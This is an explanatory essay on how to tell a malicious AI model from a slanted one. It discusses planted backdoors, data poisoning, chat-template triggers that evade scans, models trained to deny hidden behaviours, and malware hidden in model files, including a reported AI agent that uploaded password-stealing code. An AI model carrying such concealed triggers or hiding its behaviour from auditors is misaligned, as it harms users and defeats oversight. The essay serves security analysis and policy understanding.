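# Where to draw the line between a malicious AI model and a slanted one

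## How harmful or slanted behaviour gets into a model

A malicious AI model is one that someone has designed or altered to cause harm or work against the purpose of the system around it. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, uses roughly this definition. A slanted model gives answers that lean systematically across topics, groups or viewpoints. Examples include political leanings and silence about certain subjects. Measuring the size of a slant requires a stated baseline.

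Malicious and slanted models can be hard to tell apart in practice, even though the definitions are distinct, because "harm" and "purpose" both depend on who is judging. A ministry may regard a foreign chatbot's silence about a war as harm, while the developer regards it as part of the product's purpose. The techniques also overlap, since the kind of training that makes a model polite can also make it favour a political party or misbehave whenever a code word appears.

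### What a model consists of

A model artifact is the whole folder of files that someone receives when they download a model, including any code in it. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), a technical note about a widely used site for sharing models, lists the usual contents: a readme, configuration files, files for the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units the model can process), several large weight files and sometimes custom Python code. A chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects, often comes with these files.

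Language models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units. A model's weights are the learned numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another, and they determine how the model responds. Other code has to load and interpret the weights, so the model's behaviour also depends on small files that few users open.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Developers of other models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters. Users see the system's output, so the cause of a strange answer may lie outside the model.

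### How training and instructions shape behaviour

Training starts with pretraining. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, filter it, and have the model repeatedly predict the next word. Each error slightly changes the model's weights. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which can plausibly continue any text but is not yet a good assistant.

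Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers show the model good answers, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Someone has to decide which answers are good, and on a contested subject that decision favours some views over others. Fine-tuning can continue after an open-weight model is released, because anyone can fine-tune a copy and publish the result.

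The last source of harmful or slanted behaviour is the system prompt, a set of written instructions that the operator places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The operator can edit it in minutes without changing the model's weights. Newsday (2025) reported that the instructions Elon Musk's company xAI published for its chatbot Grok in May 2025 included the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Some readers will find that line sensible and others will find it slanted, but its publication lets anyone read it.

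### Why nobody can read a behaviour off the weights

A programmer can look through an ordinary program's source code for the line that sends a file to a stranger, but a model's weights contain no such line. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, which are numbers, and what it has learned is spread across many of them at once. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that existing methods for looking inside a model rest on major simplifications and can mislead. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, written for Trend Micro, Verma and Patel call planted behaviour nearly invisible to code review. Trend Micro sells security products, but research from people with nothing to sell points to the same conclusion.

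*AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 language models. Researchers implanted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each model and trained it not to admit to the behaviour when asked directly. An automated investigator then tried to identify the behaviour using different tools. It did best with tools that prompt the model from outside, especially auxiliary models that generate varied prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals helped in some cases. The 14 behaviours include both secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Many people openly oppose AI regulation, so presumably this view is worrying in a model because it is concealed.

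*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning suspect models in a restricted way, on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. This exposed hidden behaviours even without the context that triggers them. The method worked in controlled settings but has not yet been compared with other auditing methods. For now, a test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviours.

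### Four places where the behaviour can sit

The simplest place to put harmful behaviour is in ordinary code in the model's folder. In May 2026 the AI security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter release and copied its description almost word for word. The readme told users to run a script, which on Windows machines fetched a program that stole passwords. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) gives a figure of about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours but describes it as almost certainly inflated. The theft did not involve anything a neural network had learned. Safer file formats give only partial protection, because a folder whose weight files contain only data may still include code that the user is told to run, as the guide *Operate local AI responsibly* points out.

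The second place is the weights. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned an open-weight model from Meta to refuse harmful requests but comply when certain words followed the request. This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. What the model then does is called the payload. Without the trigger, the model largely kept refusing, so a tester who did not know the words could easily have passed it as safe.

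Harmful or slanted behaviour can also get in through a third place, the instructions around the model. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about baseball or video games. According to Newsday, xAI blamed an unauthorised change that directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. Instructions can also be placed in the chat template, where they are less visible. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) showed that someone can redistribute a legitimate model with a template altered to add hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appears. The weights are unchanged, so comparing them with the developer's copy would not reveal the tampering. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on the largest platform for open models.

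The fourth place is training data, which has no effect until a model is trained on it. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes huge amounts of propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched for it in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counts roughly 40,000 English-language pages from the network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

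It is harder to establish whether such pages change a model's answers. DFRLab gave a large Meta model the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. The same test found no trace of nearly 10,000 archived pages from a different Russian operation. Most of the Pravda material is too recent for that model to have trained on it. DFRLab's prediction that the material "will almost certainly skew" later models therefore goes beyond what the lab measured.

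In an often-cited study, Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, and Anthropic, which took part in the work, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The result is also a poor guide to propaganda, because a claim about Ukraine competes with everything else people have written about Ukraine, while a rare trigger phrase has no competition in the training data.

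### Who may have put it there

The developer is the most obvious possible source of harmful or slanted behaviour, since it chooses the data, the raters and the system prompt. An insider may also act against the developer's wishes. xAI gave this explanation for the Grok episode, and had given a similar one in February 2025, after someone instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. The explanation may well be true, but xAI has the most to gain from it. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck concluded from Grok's near-identical answers that somebody had hard-coded them. Her reasoning shows that someone intervened, but not who. Outside contractors are another possible source, because they often supply fine-tuning data and, as Souly and colleagues note, an adversary could infiltrate them.

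With open-weight models, the person responsible may be a stranger who uploads an altered copy. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same malicious script, some using the names of well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The original developers had no part in this. Users in such cases need provenance, the record of who made and changed a model and what data they used, but this record is often incomplete. Bengio and colleagues report that companies usually say little about their training data, partly to protect trade secrets.

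Someone who seeds the web with text, as the Pravda network does, never modifies a model directly and may not know which models the text will reach.

Sometimes nobody intends the slant. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed note, reports an April 2025 test of four popular chatbots with 13 prompts drawn from Kremlin disinformation. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, most of which marked the claim as unverified or disputed. The company NewsGuard had earlier reported that chatbots repeated Pravda claims in 33% of answers. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using prompts designed to evade safety filters and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. In their test, the Pravda citations came almost entirely from narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. They call such a gap a data void,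 where the chatbot's search finds a bad source because no good one exists.

The study used only thirteen prompts and tested chatbots with live web search, while DFRLab examined an archive used for training, so both findings can be right. People can also fill a void deliberately, so an innocent explanation for the chatbot's answer does not rule out intent by those who wrote the page.

### What depends on the label

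Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter for breaking its terms of service after HiddenLayer reported it. In a security advisory, HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the files on a Windows computer to treat the machine as fully compromised, wipe it and change every password stored there. Such advice makes sense only for malicious code, not for a slanted chatbot.

Governments can take stronger measures. The US government can exclude a supplier from contracts if it finds a supply-chain risk, which in procurement law means the danger that someone sabotages or manipulates a product the government uses. A general ban would go further, and an opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban could reach even open-weight models, because most users get them from a hosting site or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers. The ban would not reach companies and customers outside US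 jurisdiction, and no one can recall copies already downloaded. Prosecution requires a person to charge and, for most serious offences, proof of intent.

If a model is merely slanted, the dispute may be about values. Critics can publish measurements, customers can choose another product, and the developer can defend the slant or change it. Mistakes in either direction do harm. Calling a slant malicious can give a government a security pretext for suppressing a viewpoint, while dismissing a deliberately planted leak as a quirk leaves it in place.

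### Two invented cases

An accounting firm downloads an open-weight model and connects it to its internal files to draft replies to clients. The model works well for months. Then an email arrives containing a certain code word, and the model's reply includes the firm's passwords. The code word is the trigger and the leak is the payload. Sending data out of a system without its owner's permission is called exfiltration.

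A public library offers its visitors a chatbot. When they ask about taxes, schools or housing, it describes one party's programme warmly and the rival party's with reservations. It does this every day for every visitor, but it doesn't send passwords to anyone.

The password model differs from the party model in several ways. It misbehaves only when triggered, while a librarian could document the party model's slant in an afternoon. The accounting firm never agreed to the leak, and people can recognise it as harmful whatever their politics. Judging the party model's slant requires a baseline, and supporters of the two parties will not agree on one. The secret code word also suggests that someone planned the leak, whereas the party model's warm tone could have come from web text, the raters or a decision by the developer.

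These features do not always occur together. Suppose the party model is even-handed all year and praises its party only in the week before an election. It now has a trigger and looks planned, but still nothing leaves the library's computers. Or suppose the password model leaks by accident, because the firm fine-tuned it on old documents in which the word appeared next to the passwords. In DFRLab's tests, Meta's model did something similar with harmless data, supplying a company's phone number and web address when it received the company's name. The accidental password leak would harm the accounting firm as much as a planted one, but there would be nobody to accuse of planting it. Anyone who calls one of these models malicious and another slanted needs to say which feature the distinction depends on.

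## What makes ordinary software malicious

Security specialists have been defining malicious software for decades, and their definitions may help distinguish a malicious model from a slanted one. The definitions differ, but they mostly combine the same four elements: an unauthorised function, an adverse effect, intent and concealment.

### The definitions and their elements

NIST, the US standards institute, defines malicious code as software or firmware "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that will harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. A program that steals passwords breaches confidentiality, one that scrambles files damages integrity, and one that crashes a server disrupts availability. The definition requires an unauthorised function, an adverse effect and intent, but not concealment.

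Other official definitions differ. Another that NIST lists covers anything that someone intentionally inserts into a system "for a harmful purpose", and doesn't mention authorisation. Zeltser, in *What is Malware?*, quotes a NIST guide on protecting desktops and laptops that makes concealment a condition, defining malware as a program "covertly inserted into another program" with the intent to destroy data or otherwise compromise the victim's system. IADC Lexicon's *Malicious Code* gives two US government definitions. One closely follows NIST's, while the other covers any software that compromises a system by performing an unauthorised function, whatever its author intended. Nobody can settle the matter by citing an authority, since NIST's *Glossary* warns that its entries are generally not "official" or "preferred" definitions.

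MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw. Most of the flaws are mistakes, but the entry for embedded malicious code covers code that someone added on purpose. Its definition is nearly circular, since it describes such code as code that "appears to be malicious in nature". The definitions of specific types are more informative. A Trojan horse does something useful but also contains hidden code that violates the security policy of the user or administrator, according to GCVE's *Trojan Horse*, a copy of the CWE entry in a vulnerability database. A trapdoor is a hidden way to bypass the normal security checks by giving the software a special input. A logic bomb does nothing until some condition holds, and a time bomb is a logic bomb whose condition is a date. Trapdoors and logic bombs are the most similar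 to a backdoor in a model, which also activates in response to a trigger.

These names are imprecise. MITRE notes that definitions of "Trojan horse" have varied widely and that the term fits almost any malicious code. The category is still in use, however. CVELogic's *CWE-506 (Embedded Malicious Code)* lists an incident from 11 May 2026, when an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, a framework for building AI applications, on the main site for sharing Python packages.

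| Definition | Unauthorised function | Adverse effect | Intent | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code, NIST | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Malware, NIST guide in Zeltser | Implied | Need only be intended | Required | Required |
| Malicious code, shorter version in IADC Lexicon | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Trojan horse, CWE entry in GCVE | Required, as a breach of security policy | Not required | Not required | Required |

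Computer scientists have also looked for a definition general enough to cover every kind of malware. A formal definition from 2010 is based on the principle that malware makes other software incorrect. The same principle is used to define harmless software, anti-malware and software that repairs the damage. The definition leaves out intent and concealment, which suits a formal theory because an author's state of mind can't be calculated. But software is only incorrect relative to a specification, so someone must first specify how the system should behave.

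### Why no single element is enough

A disk formatter erases everything on a drive, but it isn't malicious, because the owner asked for the erasure. If someone hides the same routine inside a free game, the game is malware. The textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* says that what malware is "depends on context, not functionality alone". Its example is an SSH server, a program that lets people log in to a computer remotely. Administrators install SSH servers every day, but an intruder may also install one to get back in later.

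Harm can also come from a mistake. A backup program with a bug may delete the files it should have copied, which its owner never authorised. This program looks malicious under the shorter definition in the IADC Lexicon, but most people would call it defective. The difference matters in practice because the publisher of a defective program will normally want to fix it. A definition that requires intent separates bugs from malware.

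Intent alone catches too much, however. Suppose a man writes a calculator in the hope that it will somehow ruin his former employer, but it only does correct arithmetic. The calculator is harmless, and NIST's wording excludes it because the wording concerns what the software is intended to do, not how the author feels. A harder case is a virus that never runs because its author made a mistake. The NIST guide that Zeltser quotes would cover it, since the author intended to destroy data, but a definition that requires an actual effect would not. Anyone deciding whether to delete the file will prefer the wider definition, because the virus may work on another machine.

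Many definitions of malicious software leave out concealment, with good reason. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and openly displays a demand for payment, and an intruder can wipe a disk with an accurately named, fully documented tool. Concealment matters mainly because people can't authorise something they don't know about. The people who ran the script in the fake Privacy Filter repository had agreed to run a privacy tool, but not to have their passwords stolen.

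Authorisation may be the most useful of the four elements, and computer crime statutes also rely on it. But a program can be unauthorised without being malicious, such as a chess game that an employee installs against office rules.

### Potentially unwanted programs

Many real programs only partly meet these conditions. For example, a free video player may come with an advertising toolbar that the publisher mentions deep in the terms and conditions. The user has agreed to it in a sense, and the harm is some lost privacy and a slower computer. Security companies call such software a "potentially unwanted program" and flag it as objectionable without calling it malicious.

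Consent was in dispute in *Zango Inc v. Kaspersky Lab Inc* (2009), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Zango gave people free videos, games and music if they installed one of its programs and accepted advertisements while they browsed. Kaspersky, which distributed Russian-made security software, classified the programs as adware, a type of malware, and blocked them. Zango replied that it installed nothing without consent and made removal easy. But in 2006, after an investigation into alleged deceptive practices, it had signed a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission that required express consent and a working way to uninstall, though it admitted no wrongdoing. Zango also said that McAfee, Norton and Webroot warned users about its programs but let them continue. If so, competent security companies treated the same software differently.

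The judges held that Kaspersky was immune under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that protects companies whose tools help users block obscene, violent or "otherwise objectionable" material. Zango had failed to argue in time that its programs fell outside that phrase, and the judges never decided which company was right about them.

Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried that a company could use the immunity to block a competitor, or to block content "merely at its malicious whim". He imagined a web browser that secretly filtered search results to exclude sites critical of the browser's maker or favourable to its rivals. Such a browser would be slanted, though it would not steal data or damage files. Fisher doubted that Congress had meant to leave the victims of such blocking without a remedy.

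### When "malicious" is a statement of fact

A dispute of the kind Fisher had feared reached the same court ten years later. Enigma Software and Malwarebytes sell competing security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. In October 2016 Malwarebytes announced a tougher policy on potentially unwanted programs, with eight criteria. These included deceptive advertising, difficulty in uninstalling, and "predominantly negative feedback or ratings from the user community". Anyone can check whether a program uninstalls properly, but another criterion, whether it "diminishes user experience", is largely a matter of taste. Malwarebytes added that it would sometimes list a program that did not neatly fit the criteria, that it sometimes got things wrong, and that it might change the criteria without notice.

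Malwarebytes's software then began flagging and quarantining two Enigma products, SpyHunter and RegHunter. Malwarebytes called them scareware, meaning programs that present harmless files as alarming problems. Enigma said that its products posed no threat and that Malwarebytes was retaliating for a lawsuit against one of its affiliates. In December 2016 Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes's products. Malwarebytes responded by blocking Enigma's websites and describing them as malicious in a pop-up.

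In the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), two of the three judges held that section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a rival's program for anticompetitive reasons. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the statute contains no such exception. The law professor Eric Goldman agrees with her, and in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity* he calls the exception "totally unhelpful". He is not a neutral observer, having helped file a brief that unsuccessfully urged the Supreme Court to hear the case.

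The Lanham Act, the federal statute on false advertising, covers false statements of fact but not opinions, so the Ninth Circuit had to decide in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023) which of the two "malicious" was. The judges held, again by two votes to one, that "malicious" and "threat" are more fact than opinion when a security company applies them to a competitor's software. The majority reasoned that a reasonable customer would take the words to mean malware, and that evidence can show whether something is malware, because the term implies that someone created it to gain unauthorised access to a computer "for some nefarious purpose". They considered "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a factual claim. They did not find that Malwarebytes's labels were false, because at that early stage of the case they had to assume that Enigma's allegations were true.

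Judge Patrick Bumatay, who dissented, thought all three labels were opinions. He counted at least 20 definitions of "threat" in NIST's glossary and pointed out that Malwarebytes had called only Enigma's websites malicious, not its programs. His best example is adware. It may track users' browsing without their noticing, but it also funds free software, and users have typically accepted terms that allow the tracking, so people will disagree about whether its purpose is nefarious.

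This is a difficulty for the majority, who said malware can take the form of adware, but it hardly arises with a program that steals passwords. "Malicious" seems to be a factual claim when software clearly lacks permission and clearly does damage. The less clear either of these is, the closer the word comes to an opinion.

Tushnet (2024) reports in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* that the trial court refused to dismiss the case again in June 2024. Malwarebytes had argued that its warnings were part of how its product worked, not advertising. But Enigma had shown screens from the free version in which the word "threats" appeared near an "Upgrade Now" button. It also alleged that hundreds of customers had complained, some because they believed Enigma's products were malware. Malwarebytes's user guide described potentially unwanted programs as non-malware, but its default setting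 treated them as malware. A security company that finds more threats may well sell more subscriptions, which is a reason to check the evidence behind the label.

### Protest and damage in the same package

The Enigma dispute was commercial, but a political one arose in March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It concerned node-ipc, a free package that helps programs exchange messages and had about a million downloads a week. Snyk's *Alert* (2022) reconstructs the events. Snyk sells tools for checking such packages and promotes them in the article, but its account is based on differences between successive published versions of node-ipc.

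On 7 March the package's maintainer released a version that looked up the computer's location and, if it was in Russia or Belarus, replaced the contents of files with a heart emoji. The release's description didn't mention this, and the country names were encoded, so a casual reader of the code would not have noticed them. About ten hours later the maintainer released almost the same code under a higher version number. Snyk suggests this was possibly to trigger automatic updates. The next release, about five hours after that, removed the destructive code.

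Later on 8 March the maintainer released another version with a module called peacenotwar, which displayed a message about the war and left a text file on the user's desktop. This time the package's description disclosed that it used the module. A week later the maintainer added peacenotwar to an older, stable branch of node-ipc that many projects relied on, including the command-line tool of Vue.js, a popular framework for building web pages. Users of the Unity game engine were surprised to find the file on their desktops, and Unity issued a fix on 16 March.

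The two node-ipc releases had the same author and served the same cause, so neither factor explains why one was worse. The release that overwrote files meets every condition in NIST's definition, and the maintainer had also hidden what it did. It was a logic bomb triggered by the computer's location, so a tester in Berlin would have seen nothing wrong. The release that left a message did little harm beyond adding an unexpected file, but most of the people affected had not knowingly agreed to it. They had installed some other program and had no reason to read node-ipc's description.

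A political motive doesn't make a harmless message malicious or excuse destroying someone's files. If the file on the desktop had praised the invasion, it would have offended many more people but done no more damage to their computers. If the destructive version had replaced files with blank pages instead of hearts, its victims would have lost just as much.

The official vulnerability record makes the same distinction. NIST's *CVE-2022-23812 Detail* describes the versions that overwrite files as containing "malicious code". The fuller copy in INCIBE's *CVE-2022-23812* (2022), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, attributes only "potentially undesired behavior" to the later module. Both reproduce a record that Snyk published, so they don't count as independent judgements. CNCF's *npm Library 'node-ipc' Sabotaged with npm Library 'peacenotwar' in Protest*, an entry in an open-source foundation's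 catalogue of incidents, classifies the whole episode as "malicious maintainer". That label describes a person, so it covers both the message and the destruction.

Snyk declared its support for Ukraine but still advised developers to avoid node-ipc altogether. It also asked whether anyone could again trust the maintainer, who had more than 40 other packages. If a maintainer has destroyed users' files, a company can reasonably refuse their software without arguing that a protest message is malware.

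US law also makes some allowance for expression. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which Judge Bumatay quotes in his Ninth Circuit dissent, defines a cybersecurity threat as an action "not protected by the First Amendment" that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data.

### Which elements apply to a model that runs no code

The usual definitions of malicious code cover software, firmware and scripts. They apply unchanged to any files in a model's folder that run code. Taken literally, they don't cover the weights, which are only numbers.

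NIST separately defines a machine-learning *trojan* as a malicious modification to a model that is difficult to detect and can alter the system's intended function when an attacker gives a trigger signal. The trigger must also be rare in normal use, so that users don't become suspicious. Concealment is central to this definition, though NIST's definition of malicious code leaves it out. The trojan definition drops confidentiality, integrity and availability, and describes the result only as "a malicious behavior desired by the attacker", without explaining what makes a behavior malicious. It therefore gives little help with the library chatbot that praises one party only in the week before an election. It also assumes an attacker who interferes with a model's intended function, which is an awkward fit for a developer who deliberately trains a trigger into its own model.

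The adverse-effect element is easy to apply to a model that can act on other systems. The accounting firm's model breached confidentiality when it emailed out passwords, just as a password-stealing program would. The element is harder to apply to the library's chatbot, which only writes text. In security, integrity means that nobody has altered data or a system without permission, so a slanted answer doesn't breach it. A visitor who reads a biased summary of a tax plan has lost no data. If the summary counted as a breach of integrity, so would a misleading newspaper article.

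Authorisation is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a disk formatter, because the model has no complete list of functions and will attempt almost anything a user asks. Its owner can still limit which files it may read and where it may send messages, and can check logs to see whether it exceeded those limits. A model doesn't normally need permission to express an opinion, but if the library instructed its chatbot to treat all parties evenly, favouring one would breach that instruction.

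Intent and concealment still matter when judging a model, but much of the usual evidence for them is missing. Anyone who decoded the text in node-ipc could see that the program checked for Russia and Belarus, and nobody writes such a check by accident. Disguised text in an ordinary program is suspicious because programmers usually want their colleagues to read their code. A model's weights are unreadable even when the developer is honest, so their being unreadable isn't evidence of concealment. Better evidence would be a false description from the publisher, or training that taught the model to deny a behaviour, as AuditBench deliberately did with its test models.

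## Malicious code inside model files

The definitions of malicious code are easiest to apply when a model's files contain ordinary code. An analyst who knows nothing about neural networks can extract the code, read it and see whether it gives an outsider control of the computer.

### Why opening a model can run code

To share a trained model, a developer saves it as a file, and the recipient's software rebuilds the model from that file. Pickle, Python's standard tool for this, can save almost any object by storing instructions for rebuilding it. The recipient's computer then follows those instructions, including any that someone has added that have nothing to do with the model.

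In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) compared 15 file formats and rated pickle and four close relatives as vulnerable. Four formats from TensorFlow and Keras, two frameworks for building neural networks, were partly vulnerable because they allow custom operations or Python code. The other six had no known way of running code. The researchers trace the problem to a tension between flexibility and security, because a format that can save any unusual model design can also save malware.

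### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face developed safetensors, a format that holds only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. The file contains no instructions for the loading software to follow, so opening it cannot start a program. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the loader also rejects any file with unexplained extra content.

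This protection covers only the weight file, not any code elsewhere in the model's folder. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that the software company JFrog reported on 24 November 2026. An AI agent had published a fake Llama model with accompanying code that stole passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

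Safe file formats also don't protect against malicious chat templates. GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers, was among the six that Zhao and colleagues considered safe. In November 2026 Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face, from two uploaders who had altered the chat template so that the model would prompt a user, or an AI agent with access to the computer, to run something harmful. Switching to safetensors would not have prevented this, because safetensors models come with the same kind of template in a separate file.

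Researchers also disagree about whether GGUF files can run code directly. JFrog (2025) lists GGUF among the formats that can run code while the model is answering. Düzgün points out that C++ loaders give a template no access to the operating system. Both may be right, since the answer seems to depend on which program opens the file.

### Cases and counts

In February 2025 ReversingLabs, which sells software-scanning tools, described two Hugging Face models containing code that connected the user's computer to a fixed internet address and let someone there control the computer. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs had reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved the scanner. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in the same catalogue as node-ipc, records the case as an abuse of the trust people place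 in models on the site.

Larger scans differ widely in how common they make such models seem. Zhao and colleagues ran theirs with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* and JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) come from companies that sell scanners. Düzgün was presenting a free tool for checking GGUF files.

| Scan | Searched | Counted | Found |
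|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | More than 705,000 models | Malicious models | 91 |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Models with any "unsafe/suspicious" issue | 51,700 |
| JFrog, 2025 | Hugging Face, which gained 1.4 million models that year | Malicious models with working payloads | 495 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | Malicious GGUF models | 5 |

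The differences come mostly from what each scan counted. Protect AI treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", reasoning that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The 51,700 models it counted are therefore worth checking, but most may be harmless. Zhao and colleagues found about one malicious model in 7,700. JFrog's figure would be roughly one in 2,800 if all 495 had been new that year, but the company does not claim they were.

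None of these counts measures harm. JFrog itself calls the number of malicious packages "the least useful measure of supply chain risk", because a handful of packages in other software repositories did more damage than tens of thousands of others. Düzgün's five models had 2,428 downloads in total. The article's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, as is acknowledged in the text.

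### False alarms and test files

JFrog examined every Hugging Face model that pickle scanning had marked unsafe and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog itself judged which alarms were false, and it published the figure while launching a competing scanner. But its explanation is plausible. The existing scanners mainly looked for functions that attackers often use, and legitimate machine-learning libraries use some of them too. More than 28,000 other models carried the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. Users who see that label on popular models will soon ignore it.

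The 96% is the share of alarms that were false. The share of harmless models that set off an alarm can be much lower, because even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are very rare. Suppose one model in 7,700 is malicious, as in the 2024 scan, and a scanner catches them all but also flags one harmless model in 300. Among a million models, it will correctly flag about 130 and wrongly flag about 3,300, so 96% of its alarms will be false.

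Scanners also miss some malicious models. JFrog found a model marked safe that fetched a second, malicious model when someone loaded it. Nobody knows how often this happens, because measuring it would require a complete list of the malicious models on the site.

Some of the alarms come from files that security researchers upload to test scanners. One such file is named "THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP", where FP stands for false positive. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* shows a scan report for a file called danger.dat, from a repository named after EICAR, the harmless file used to test antivirus programs. Names are weak evidence, though, since an attacker can also call a file benign.

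The code's behavior is better evidence. JFrog says one model had "clear malicious intent" because it opened the Windows calculator, but concedes that the command itself seems harmless. Security researchers often open the calculator to prove that a file can run commands. The model shows that an attack is possible but does no damage, so JFrog's label seems wrong. The two models that ReversingLabs found are harder to classify. They did not imitate any popular model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a proof of concept. But their code connected to a real address, and anyone who loaded them could have lost control of their computer, whatever the author intended.

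JFrog took a similar view of about 100 models flagged in an earlier scan. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports its comment that other researchers may have uploaded some of them, but that they were still hazardous. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to open a file, but it isn't enough to accuse the uploader. A count of "malicious models" may include files from both attackers and careless researchers. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes an automatic check that clears false alarms caused by research files. The methodology section of its 2026 report doesn't explain how the company applied such a check to the 495.

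### Who is at fault if a model is a program

The security policy for Google's TensorFlow states, under the heading "TensorFlow models are programs", that using an untrusted model "is equivalent to running untrusted code". It advises people to run such models in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a program cannot reach anything valuable. If a model does damage because someone ignored this advice, the developers do not treat it as a vulnerability in TensorFlow.

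The policy determines only whether Google has something to fix. It does not excuse whoever planted the code, and it leaves users responsible for deciding which models to trust. That is a lot to ask of them when, in the policy's words, there are "no good ways to detect malicious models".

Keras lets developers store Python code inside a model, and older versions ran that code without a check. CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) records Google's view that this was not a vulnerability because the documentation already covered the risk. The center, which publishes warnings about software flaws with US government sponsorship, published a numbered vulnerability anyway. It wanted to give people a reason to upgrade to a version that refuses such code by default in the newer Keras format.

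The center reasons that many newcomers download models from public sites and may assume that a model loaded with a trusted library will only calculate predictions. It therefore wants framework developers and hosting sites to make the software fit that assumption as far as possible. It also asks model creators to avoid formats that can carry code. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) likewise recommends that developers choose a safe format or convert their models before sharing them.

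The center has the better case, at least on default settings. Few people read a framework's security policy before opening a model, so a warning there is poor evidence that they accepted the risk. But Google is right that models can be programs, so the presence of code alone cannot make a model malicious. ReversingLabs accepts that Python code in a pickle file "does not always indicate malicious intent", but says publishers should document it and get approval for it. An undocumented function that connects to a stranger's computer is unauthorised and much harder to explain than one that resizes images.

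### What gets a vulnerability number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program numbers publicly known security flaws so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also mentions conditions that allow a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy".

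Assigning a CVE number to code does not mean judging it malicious. The CVE rules forbid numbers for "general purpose deliberately malicious code", because malware is not a weakness in somebody's product, but allow them for products that someone has modified to become malicious. The destructive versions of node-ipc fit this exception and received a number. The fake Privacy Filter was malicious from the start, so a security advisory and removal from the site were the more natural response.

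CVE numbers usually go to the software that opens a model file, so a malicious model can have no number even when the honest developer's loader it exploits has one. In September 2026, for example, HiddenLayer listed CVE-2026-79721 for MLflow, a tool for managing models, because a malicious model could make MLflow run code while loading it.

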